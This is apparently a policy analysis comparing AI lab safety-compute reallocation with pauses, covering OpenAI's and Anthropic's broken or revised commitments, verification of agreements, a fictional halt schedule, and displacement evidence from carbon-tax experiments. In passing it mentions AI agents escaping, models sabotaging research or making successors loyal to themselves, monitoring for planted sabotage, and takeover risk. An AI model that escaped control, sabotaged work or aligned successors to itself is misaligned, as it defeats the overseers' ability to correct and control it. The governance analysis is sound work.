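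A pause has no such natural supporters, and Leicht considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. But the version of reallocation that appeals to technology companies sends the chips to customers, not to safety research. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe was 63% when a lab moved all its research compute to customers for a year, compared with 20% when it gave its capability compute to safety. The shift that is easiest to win political support for could do much less for safety than its supporters expect.

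### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack argues that the US can slow its labs without being overtaken by China, the usual objection to a slowdown, because the main US advantage is computing power. US models are only a few months ahead, but the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which amounts to a lead of several years.

A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the US lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable, because research does not speed up in proportion to compute. If both labs give research the same share of their compute, the US lab could cut its research compute to about 29% of the present level and still keep pace. Tarn now uses 50% of its compute for capabilities, so a 15% cap would reduce that to 30% of the present level, which is almost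 the same cut.

During a complete halt, by contrast, China gains on the US throughout. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, which Amodei gives as the usual maximum, the US could stop for about that long before China caught up. By Parrack's reasoning, it could continue research at a reduced pace for much longer. This is a strong argument for a partial shift, as long as China is the rival that matters most. Competing US labs have no such compute gap between them, so the argument does not apply to one of them slowing down alone.

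If China used half its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would also have 17 times as much compute as China left over for other purposes.

These figures are for Chinese labs working alone. If two Chinese labs of equal size pooled their chips, the US lab's advantage in compute would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times. Parrack takes seriously the possibility that China would pool its compute when the US could not. Weaker export controls could also reduce the advantage. Theft could remove the US lead in models overnight, although a slower pace would give labs time to improve their security.

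Slowing US labs would also slow China to some extent. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of US models, and AI Futures Project points out that a slowdown would leave them with less capable models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Parrack adds that recklessness also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October, so a steadier pace might not have slowed it much.

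### Why promises fail when they come due

Economists call a promise time-inconsistent if the person who makes it will prefer to break it when the time comes. Ulysses knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. A company needs a similar constraint, such as a legal penalty or an outside judge with real power. If it can rewrite its promise whenever it likes, little besides the risk to its reputation will stop it from doing so. Both of the best-known promises in this debate depended on reputation.

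### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left ten months later, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20%.

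The wording of OpenAI's compute pledge made it hard to enforce. The pledge set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have said at any point before mid-2027 that most of the compute was still to come. OpenAI also did not publish how much compute the team received. Outsiders learned about the shortfall only because people who knew about it spoke up.

OpenAI's pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, so it became a smaller burden as the company bought more chips, but OpenAI reportedly still fell short.

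### How Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

Anthropic's promise was about danger rather than compute. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic was to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

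Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it broadened. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic might relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it might do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

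Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Williams and Freund describe the main changes:

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Anthropic implied that it would pause | No such language |
| Future safeguards | Strict, but Anthropic could relax them if rivals did not match them | Modest, but Anthropic will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
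| Security against theft by states | A commitment for a later level | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that automates research | Anthropic had to argue that it had made the risk acceptable | Anthropic has to pursue the goals in its safety roadmap |
| Reporting | Less complete reports on individual models | An overall risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including those against chemical and biological weapons. The roadmap is a public list of safety goals, and Anthropic says they are not hard commitments.

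Anthropic's main reason was that if it slowed down and others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview that Futurism quotes, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, puts more weight on flaws in the old design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a voluntary pause was never a central goal. He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards and to test practices that regulators could later require. The policy partly achieved this. He believes Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons than it would have without the policy, because dozens of decisions across the company had to serve that one goal.

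People generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed thieves once models reached the next level, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance this would happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that it amounted to a pause. He didn't think Anthropic should do that alone. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not come soon.

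Karnofsky also thinks a lone pause would have persuaded few people. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter protections because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such unclear evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky allows that a unilateral pause could someday be the best way to warn people, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

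Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Futurism called it a flagrant contradiction of Anthropic's reason for existing. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the change as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government, though its author thinks it would have been odd for Anthropic to stop merely because of an old policy. Karnofsky holds Anthropic responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself, and he takes significant personal responsibility for the change, but he objects to treating every loosening of a policy as dishonorable.

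Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the revision but came to favor it on balance. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much its models added to the risk. They think it more honest to drop the promise openly. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought far more public scrutiny than publishing an alarming risk report. They fear other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

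The timing supports the critics, because Anthropic dropped the promise shortly before it would have become hard to keep. Version 3.0 kept one threshold for automated research, which AI meets when it compresses two years of progress into one. Within nine months, METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its earlier rate, which Cotra reads as meeting the threshold. If the old policy had still applied, Anthropic would probably have had to either pause or invoke its exception. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

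### Quiet erosion and open failure

Both companies have also halted work that they had never promised to halt.

| Measure | Promised in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives safety 20% of its 2023 compute | Yes | Reportedly never came close |
| Anthropic pauses if safeguards are not ready | Yes, with an exception | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| OpenAI pauses training in 2026 | No | Paused after its agents escaped |
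| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | No | Delay runs until at least January 2027 |

The four cases suggest that a company's judgment at the time matters more than what it announced years earlier. But four cases are too few to show that promises are useless, and the halts that companies had not promised were short.

A lab can fall short of its promised safety share without anyone deciding to break the promise. Suppose Tarn raises safety's share of its compute to 15%, and teams under pressure then relabel capability work as safety research at a rate of one percentage point of compute a month. After ten months, Tarn still reports 15%, but the real share is back at 5%. Each relabeled project may have some safety value, so every manager can defend the choice. Growth in the stock of chips weakens the promise further.

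A company breaks a promise to pause more visibly if outsiders know that the trigger has occurred. Someone senior then has to approve the forbidden training run. The promise is hardest to keep at that point, because the company has just built its most valuable model and rivals are close behind. But visibility also makes a breach more damaging, so a company may act earlier to avoid one, either by declining to declare that a model has crossed the threshold or by rewriting the policy first. Anthropic gave the temptation not to declare a crossing as a reason for revising its policy, since the prospect of a pause rewarded the company for finding its own models safe.

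The two promises also differ in what they achieve if Tarn breaks them. If it promises safety research 15% of its compute but delivers 10%, that research still gets twice as much as before. If it skips a promised pause, there is no delay, although Tarn keeps any safeguards it developed to avoid having to pause. Karnofsky's account suggests that such safeguards can be a lasting benefit, but that the push to develop them can also distort priorities. Anthropic, for example, worked hard to prevent the theft of model weights and may have neglected many small, unglamorous security improvements.

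A promised share is therefore probably easier to keep in part and harder to keep in full. Williams and Freund regret that Anthropic did not replace its old promise with more commitments that it could meet alone. They suggest, among other things, a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. They expect this would cost relatively little and make the company noticeably more accountable. Such a minimum would be a modest version of the first step in Tarn's schedule.

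### Staff during a halt

A halt also changes employees' incentives. If Tarn stops capability research and gives those researchers nothing else to do, rivals can hire them and gain their knowledge of Tarn's methods. Those who stay have a reason to argue that the safeguards are good enough, especially if they own shares in Tarn. The safety team then has to resist pressure from colleagues whose work depends on its verdict.

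Moving the researchers to safety projects reduces this pressure, but they may prefer their old subject, and they know how to describe capability work as safety work. AI agents have no careers to protect, so reassigning them causes fewer of these problems, but human managers still choose and label their projects.

Demanding rules can wear out the people who care most about safety. Karnofsky found that these people often do much of the work of complying with a policy, which can take them away from more important problems. Under either promise, staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. A team can meet a compute target by running large experiments from which it learns little, or pass a safety checklist without making a model safer.

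Employees can also help enforce a promise. Anthropic's policy gives them an anonymous way to report possible violations, and most can read the risk reports without redactions. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the July letter on pacing had signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so many employees may be willing to speak up. A secret training run during a halt involves many people, any of whom could expose it. If a company instead promises a share of its research labor to safety, an employee who sees one doubtful safety label cannot tell whether the company's total is wrong.

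### Agreements while compute grows

If several labs agree to slow down together, none of them has to fall behind the others. But each would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, so each needs evidence that the others are complying. That evidence becomes less reliable as the labs buy more chips and find better training methods.

Suppose Tarn and its rivals agree to halt large training runs but continue research. A banned run would take 50,000 chips for 100 days, which is half of Tarn's stock today and very hard to hide. If the stock doubles every six months and better methods make compute ten times as effective each year, the same run would need only 5,000 of Tarn's 400,000 chips after a year, or 1.25% of the stock. An audit with the 6% margin of error that Dean and Larsen hope for could no longer rule out a secret run after about seven months. Freezing the number of chips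 would extend this to only about 11 months, because the methods would keep improving.

A joint cap on capability compute also becomes looser over time. An error of 6% would cover 6,000 of Tarn's chips today and 48,000 after 18 months, nearly as many as it now uses for all its capability research. However, a little cheating does less damage under a cap than under a halt, because a cap already permits some capability research and the cheating lab gains only the extra chips. Under a halt, that lab may be the only one still making progress. To keep either agreement verifiable, the parties would have to improve their audits as fast as their chips and methods improve, or limit both.

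## Using both together, and whether one displaces the other

A company can shift research to safety and also promise to halt. It can adopt the two policies in sequence, halting when a partial shift is no longer enough, or apply both at once. The danger is that a company adopts the shift, which is the milder policy, presents it as proof of responsibility, and never adopts the halt.

### A schedule that ends in a halt

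One way to combine the two is to make a pause the last step of a schedule for shifting labor to safety. The schedule below is invented, for a fictional company called Vell. Vell has 50,000 research chips, of which 10,000 run AI agents and 40,000 run the agents' experiments. Whenever Vell moves agents to safety, it moves the same fraction of the experiment chips, so safety's share of research labor equals its share of research compute.

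| Threshold | Safety share of research labor | Chips for safety research | Pace of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 2,500 | 100% |
| First: models can do all of Vell's software engineering | 15% | 7,500 | 89% |
| Second: models choose experiments as well as Vell's typical researcher | 30% | 15,000 | 74% |
| Third: models outperform Vell's best researchers | 100% | 50,000 | 0% |

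The last column assumes the models and the number of chips stay the same. Raising the share from 5% to 30% gives safety research six times as many chips but slows capability research by only about a quarter. If Vell's stock of chips doubled every six months, growth would offset that slowdown in less than three months. Until the halt, the schedule mainly gets safety research done early.

Vell may resume capability research once outside evaluators confirm that its monitoring catches nearly all the sabotage a red team plants, and that state-backed thieves could not steal its weights or research secrets. Christiano proposed a similar security condition in the interview with Patel. When the halt ends, Vell returns to a safety share of 30%, not 5%.

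Suppose Vell takes six months to go from the first threshold to the second, and six more to reach the third. Suppose also that it can meet the exit condition once safety research has used 300,000 chip-months since the first threshold. Safety research has used 135,000 chip-months by the time the halt begins, so with all 50,000 chips on safety, the halt lasts 3.3 months.

Suppose tests underrate a new model, so nobody notices that it has passed the second threshold. Safety's share stays at 15%, and capability research keeps 42,500 chips instead of 35,000. Vell reaches the third threshold about a month early, having done 53,000 fewer chip-months of safety research.

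| | Schedule works | Second threshold missed | Share stays at 5% until the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months from first threshold to halt | 12 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| Safety research done by then, in chip-months | 135,000 | 82,000 | 24,000 |
| Length of halt, in months | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Months from first threshold to end of halt | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |

The halt ends on the same date in all three cases, because Vell has the same chips and the same total work to do. But if the safety research comes late, Vell has its most dangerous models for longer before it knows how to control them. The halt is also longer, and so harder to sustain while rivals keep working. Human reviewers also have to check most of the results at once.

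Vell can therefore recover from missing the second threshold if it doesn't also miss the third. But tests that underrated one model may underrate the next, and then the halt would never start. After 15.3 months, safety research would have used only 38% of the chip-months it needs, while capability research would have done 40% more work than it takes to reach the third threshold.

Vell could reduce this danger by using different kinds of tests for the two thresholds and setting a date when each step takes effect even if no test has triggered it. It should also go straight to the halt if a new model passes both thresholds at once. felipecalerof suggests circuit-breakers that trip automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. These would help if officials were slow to act, but not if the measurement was wrong.

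### Pausing first, or only when the risk is high

The AI Futures Project's August plan starts with a temporary pause, which the US government could impose with almost no preparation. Compute minimums or a waiting period would then replace the pause, and a limit on assessed risk would come last because it needs the most preparation.

The simplest pause is a customer floor of 100%. Companies could still generate training data before the pause began, and their staff could keep looking for cheaper ways to run models during it. Moving the capability agents and the people who direct them to safety projects would make the pause more valuable but harder to audit. A government could therefore start with the simple pause and let safety research resume as auditors learn to check it.

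Under a risk limit, a company slows down only when outside assessors judge the danger too high. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal rule if a government can run it well, because it rewards anything that makes development safer. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to that model, the company would have a reason to withdraw the model, not just slow down. It could also earn permission to continue by switching to methods that are safer but ten times less efficient.

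The limit gives companies less reason to do safety research whose benefits come only later. Requiring them to move the freed compute to safety would partly correct this, but the extra research would begin only when the danger was already high. That delay is why the risk ceiling did badly in Gan's model. Adding a permanent minimum for safety research to the limit would start the research earlier.

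felipecalerof would instead put every company under a cap on research compute and let it earn a higher cap by getting a safety case approved. Companies would then have a commercial reason to invest in safety research. If assessors could not decide whether a company was safe, it would stay slow by default. Lenient assessors could still do harm, but they would have to approve each increase.

### Joining a cap to a waiting period

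Lifland and Dean wrote their comparison in response to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who preferred blocking internal use of new models over reallocating compute. They lean slightly toward a cap and would ideally have both, but they think supporters should push for whichever is much easier to adopt. In August, the AI Futures Project had instead advised the government to choose between compute minimums and a waiting period.

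A cap slows research sooner, but a waiting period also affects who uses a new model, and when. The AI Futures Project points out that a waiting period delays when AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. Customers would also get a new model before the company used it for research, so the public would see what it could do while there was still time to react. People who doubt that models will improve very fast may accept a waiting period because they expect it to have little effect.

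Greenblatt's formula shows how the compute cap and the waiting period combine. If Tarn cuts capability research from 50% to 15% of its compute, that research proceeds at 30% of full speed. If Tarn must also use nine-month-old agents that are half as productive as the newest ones, the pace falls to about 20%. If models improve so fast that nine-month-old agents are only a fifth as productive, it falls to about 12%. The cap gradually weakens as Tarn's stock of chips grows, and the waiting period becomes stricter when models improve faster.

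Having both rules is also a hedge, because the cause of Anthropic's acceleration is disputed. The cap would have more effect if Tadepalli is right that compute explains much of the acceleration, and the waiting period would have more effect if METR is right that AI labor explains most of it.

The drawback is that auditors have to check both what each chip is doing and which model is doing it. To simplify this, the AI Futures Project suggests allowing AI safety research only on the compute reserved for published work. Auditors would then not have to decide whether an unpublished project was really about safety.

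### Brakes that a lab can tighten or ease

According to felipecalerof, safety work is most valuable during a critical window. A halt is a poor tool for targeting that window because it is either on or off. A pause that ends before the window opens only postpones it, and the overhang from the pause may then speed up progress and shorten the window.

The window can also move, because after enough time at one level of capability, researchers may run out of useful experiments and need slightly stronger models to learn more. A lab that can adjust its pace can let capabilities rise a little and then slow down again.

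The choice depends on how well a lab can time a pause. Suppose a lab can accept a total delay of 12 months, and at full speed it would pass through the critical window in three months. If it works at half speed for two years and the window falls within that time, it gains three extra months in the window. If it pauses for a year inside the window, it gains 12 months, but if it pauses at the wrong time, it gains nothing. The pause is therefore better on average if the lab has more than a one in four chance of timing it correctly.

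felipecalerof accepts that a pause could be right if danger rises suddenly at some level of capability, if there are no good early signs of it, or if preparation would take very long. The best plan might be to slow down on the way into the window, pause there for a while, and then let capabilities grow slowly.

The proposed brake combines a hard cap on a company's research compute with a tax that rises as the company uses more compute below the cap. The cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a misaligned model, and the tax for harms that grow gradually. The tax gets weaker over time, because companies will pay more for compute as research becomes more productive, but this also relieves some of the pressure that would build up under a fixed cap. A separate limit on single training runs prevents a company from using its whole allowance on one model. A limit on training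 runs alone would miss most research, since by one estimate for a single lab, final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute.

Whoever can loosen the limits may do so for the wrong reasons. A company losing to a rival could ask for many small increases that each seem harmless. One remedy would be to let auditors tighten the limits immediately but require published evidence before anyone loosens them.

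### The case that a partial shift displaces a halt

The displacement argument starts from the premise that a visible safety share lets a company claim it is doing enough. After its second threshold, Vell could truthfully announce that it had raised safety's share of research labor sixfold, without mentioning that capability research still had 74% of its original chips or that those chips now ran much better agents. Outsiders would find it hard to dispute a claim that this was enough, because nobody can measure the remaining risk precisely.

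The next premise is that such claims weaken support for a halt. Some people do propose milder measures instead of a halt. Leicht calls a pause a blunder and recommends pacing in the same essay, and Amodei proposed a waiting period while rejecting a pause. But Amodei had already seen little sense in a pause in 2023, so the waiting period did not change his mind. Lifland supports waiting periods and still wants a pause as soon as possible. Displacement occurs only if people who would otherwise support a halt stop supporting it because they were offered something milder.

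The argument's last premise is that a capability researcher with doubts about the work may feel better about continuing if a third of the lab works on safety. There is little direct evidence for this. The 1,134 employees who signed the July letter worked in an industry that already had safety teams, and they still thought more was needed. But they asked for tools to slow development, and nobody has tested whether they would have asked for a halt if their employers had done less for safety.

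### What the carbon tax experiments found

Researchers have studied the second premise in climate policy. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, recall that the economist Richard Thaler had noticed a lack of evidence that mild measures displace stronger ones. They ran six experiments, mainly on support for a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The milder measure was a "nudge", which changes people's behavior without forbidding anything or costing them much. Here, electricity companies would enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

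In some experiments, half the participants could only accept or reject the tax, while the other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In other experiments, everyone decided on both policies, but the order varied between participants. Nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge.

| Experiment | Support for tax when offered alone or first | Support for tax when nudge was offered alongside or first |
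|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with 401 people | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people told that the tax would raise everyday prices | 46% | 38% |
| 402 more people told about higher prices | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people told about higher prices, with a retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people who decided on one policy at a time | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, one policy at a time | 76% | 59% |
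| 379 people online, one policy at a time | 70% | 60% |

Support for the carbon tax fell in every comparison involving the green energy nudge. Three of the drops, of eight to ten points, were not statistically significant at the 5% level, but the pooled effect was, at 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies. It did reduce support for a larger social security tax, from 59% to 41%. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

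Hagmann and colleagues think that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. On average, participants rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would reduce emissions far more. In the last experiment, some participants also learned how little the nudge would achieve, and 72% of them supported the tax. Others learned that the government could use the revenue from the tax to lower other taxes, and 73% of them supported it. Either explanation was enough to remove the effect. Support for the nudge stayed at about 80% throughout.

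Later research has found similar effects with other measures. The citation index Exaly lists a long-term study from 2021, in which incentives for household recycling reduced support for other waste policies, and a 2022 paper in which prompting people to save energy themselves reduced support for national climate policy. Neither repeated the carbon tax experiments, but the recycling study followed an actual policy, whereas participants in the carbon tax experiments made only hypothetical choices.

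These findings make displacement plausible for AI, but it would probably be partial. Even the largest drop left more than half of the original support for the tax. Most participants were members of the public, whereas company boards and officials would decide on a halt. The policy school graduates, just over half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, were the closest match to these decision-makers, and they reacted much like the other participants.

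The comparison fits a small safety share best. A 20% safety floor met with chips that would otherwise serve customers resembles the nudge, because it sounds substantial but does not slow capability research. A 15% cap on capability compute is a heavy burden, so fewer people would mistake it for an easy solution.

A conditional pause can resemble the nudge too, because a company gives up little by announcing one, and the promise to stop later may reduce support for slowing down now. The AI Futures Project warns that a poorly run system of risk assessments could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Westover similarly fears that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval.

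Displacement also does harm only if a pause would otherwise have happened. In Gan's model, full speed leaves a 75% risk of catastrophe, a safety floor paid for by customers leaves 46%, and an early pause with safety research leaves 20%. Even if adopting the floor removed all chance of the pause, it would leave less risk on average unless the pause otherwise had more than a 53% chance of happening. If safety research were a quarter as productive, that threshold would fall to 33%. The case against partial measures is therefore strongest when a pause already has a good chance of happening.

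### How a partial shift could prepare for a halt

Supporters of early reallocation argue that it makes a later halt more likely. The AI Futures Project expects early pacing to set a precedent and give governments and companies practice. Its members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today, but all favor trying a moderate slowdown now. They recommend starting with a minimum share of compute for safety, set at 5% to 20%, because it has the greatest direct benefit and the rules on publishing the research need testing.

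Lifland argues that the disclosure system used to verify a cap would also be ready for use in a partial halt. Dean and Larsen add that lawmakers could write rules faster if companies had already built and tested such a system. A lab that had moved agents, experiments and staff to safety research would also know how to do it again.

To end a halt, a lab needs safety research that works. In the invented example, Vell's schedule shortens the halt from 5.5 months to 3.3 because more of that research is finished before the halt begins. A board is more likely to accept a halt if it expects the lab to meet the exit condition soon.

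Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes safety progress from capability restraint, and this limits the argument because the two are different abilities. A lab can become very good at moving agents between projects without learning to give up a more capable model. No company has yet followed a reallocation schedule to a halt, so there is no direct evidence that practice at reallocating labor makes a lab better at pausing.

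felipecalerof notes that a weak slowdown would be easier to accept now and that governments could tighten it later. But a government with the authority to slow AI might use it even when another tool would work better, which is a reason to wait to grant it until it is clearly necessary.

### Designs that make displacement less likely

In the carbon tax experiments, participants could choose the nudge without the tax. Similarly, a company that adopts a safety share now and leaves the halt for later can keep the share and never adopt the halt. If it commits to both in one schedule, as Vell does, it cannot keep the easy steps and quietly drop the halt. But a board may reject the whole schedule because of the halt.

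The correction that worked for the nudge has a close equivalent here. Whenever a company reports its safety share, it could also publish an estimate of how much the shift delays capabilities and how much risk remains. Vell would have to disclose that its 30% share slowed capability research by only about a quarter, and that growth in its chip supply could cancel that slowdown within three months. An outside auditor should make the estimate, since the company has a reason to exaggerate the delay.

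The other correction made the tax seem smaller. A company could make a halt less frightening by guaranteeing that customers keep their service and that capability researchers get safety projects. It could also practice with a short halt before any trigger occurs.

A shift to safety research is most likely to displace a conditional pause when a company sets its own safety share, takes the chips for safety work from customer use, reports only the percentage, and describes the policy as an alternative to a pause. People are less likely to mistake the shift for a complete solution if it visibly reduces the compute used for capabilities work.

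### A cap that buys time for an agreement

The AI Futures Project does not regard a cap as a replacement for stronger measures. Dean and Larsen think a 15% cap might gain a year or so, which would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that time to set up a more durable system, and they give two international examples. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's own proposal for slowing development under an agreement between countries, and Plan S comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

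The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic rules could gain at most about a year if China did not follow, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. But the agreement would take longer to arrange, since countries would have to accept one another's auditors.

Westover sets out a similar sequence. Domestic limits would be a stopgap while companies improved their security and researchers developed a science of risk assessment. Meanwhile, the United States would seek an international ban lasting until people knew how to build powerful AI safely. If negotiations failed, it would try to extend its lead by sabotaging China's AI development and use the extra time for safety work. Because this fallback could itself be dangerous, a great deal depends on whether the negotiations succeed.

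If governments let the year pass without negotiating, the cap would have displaced the agreement it was meant to make possible. Lawmakers could guard against this by writing a deadline into the cap. For example, the cap could fall from 15% to zero over the following year unless an international agreement replaced it. Companies that wanted to continue their research would then have a reason to support an agreement.
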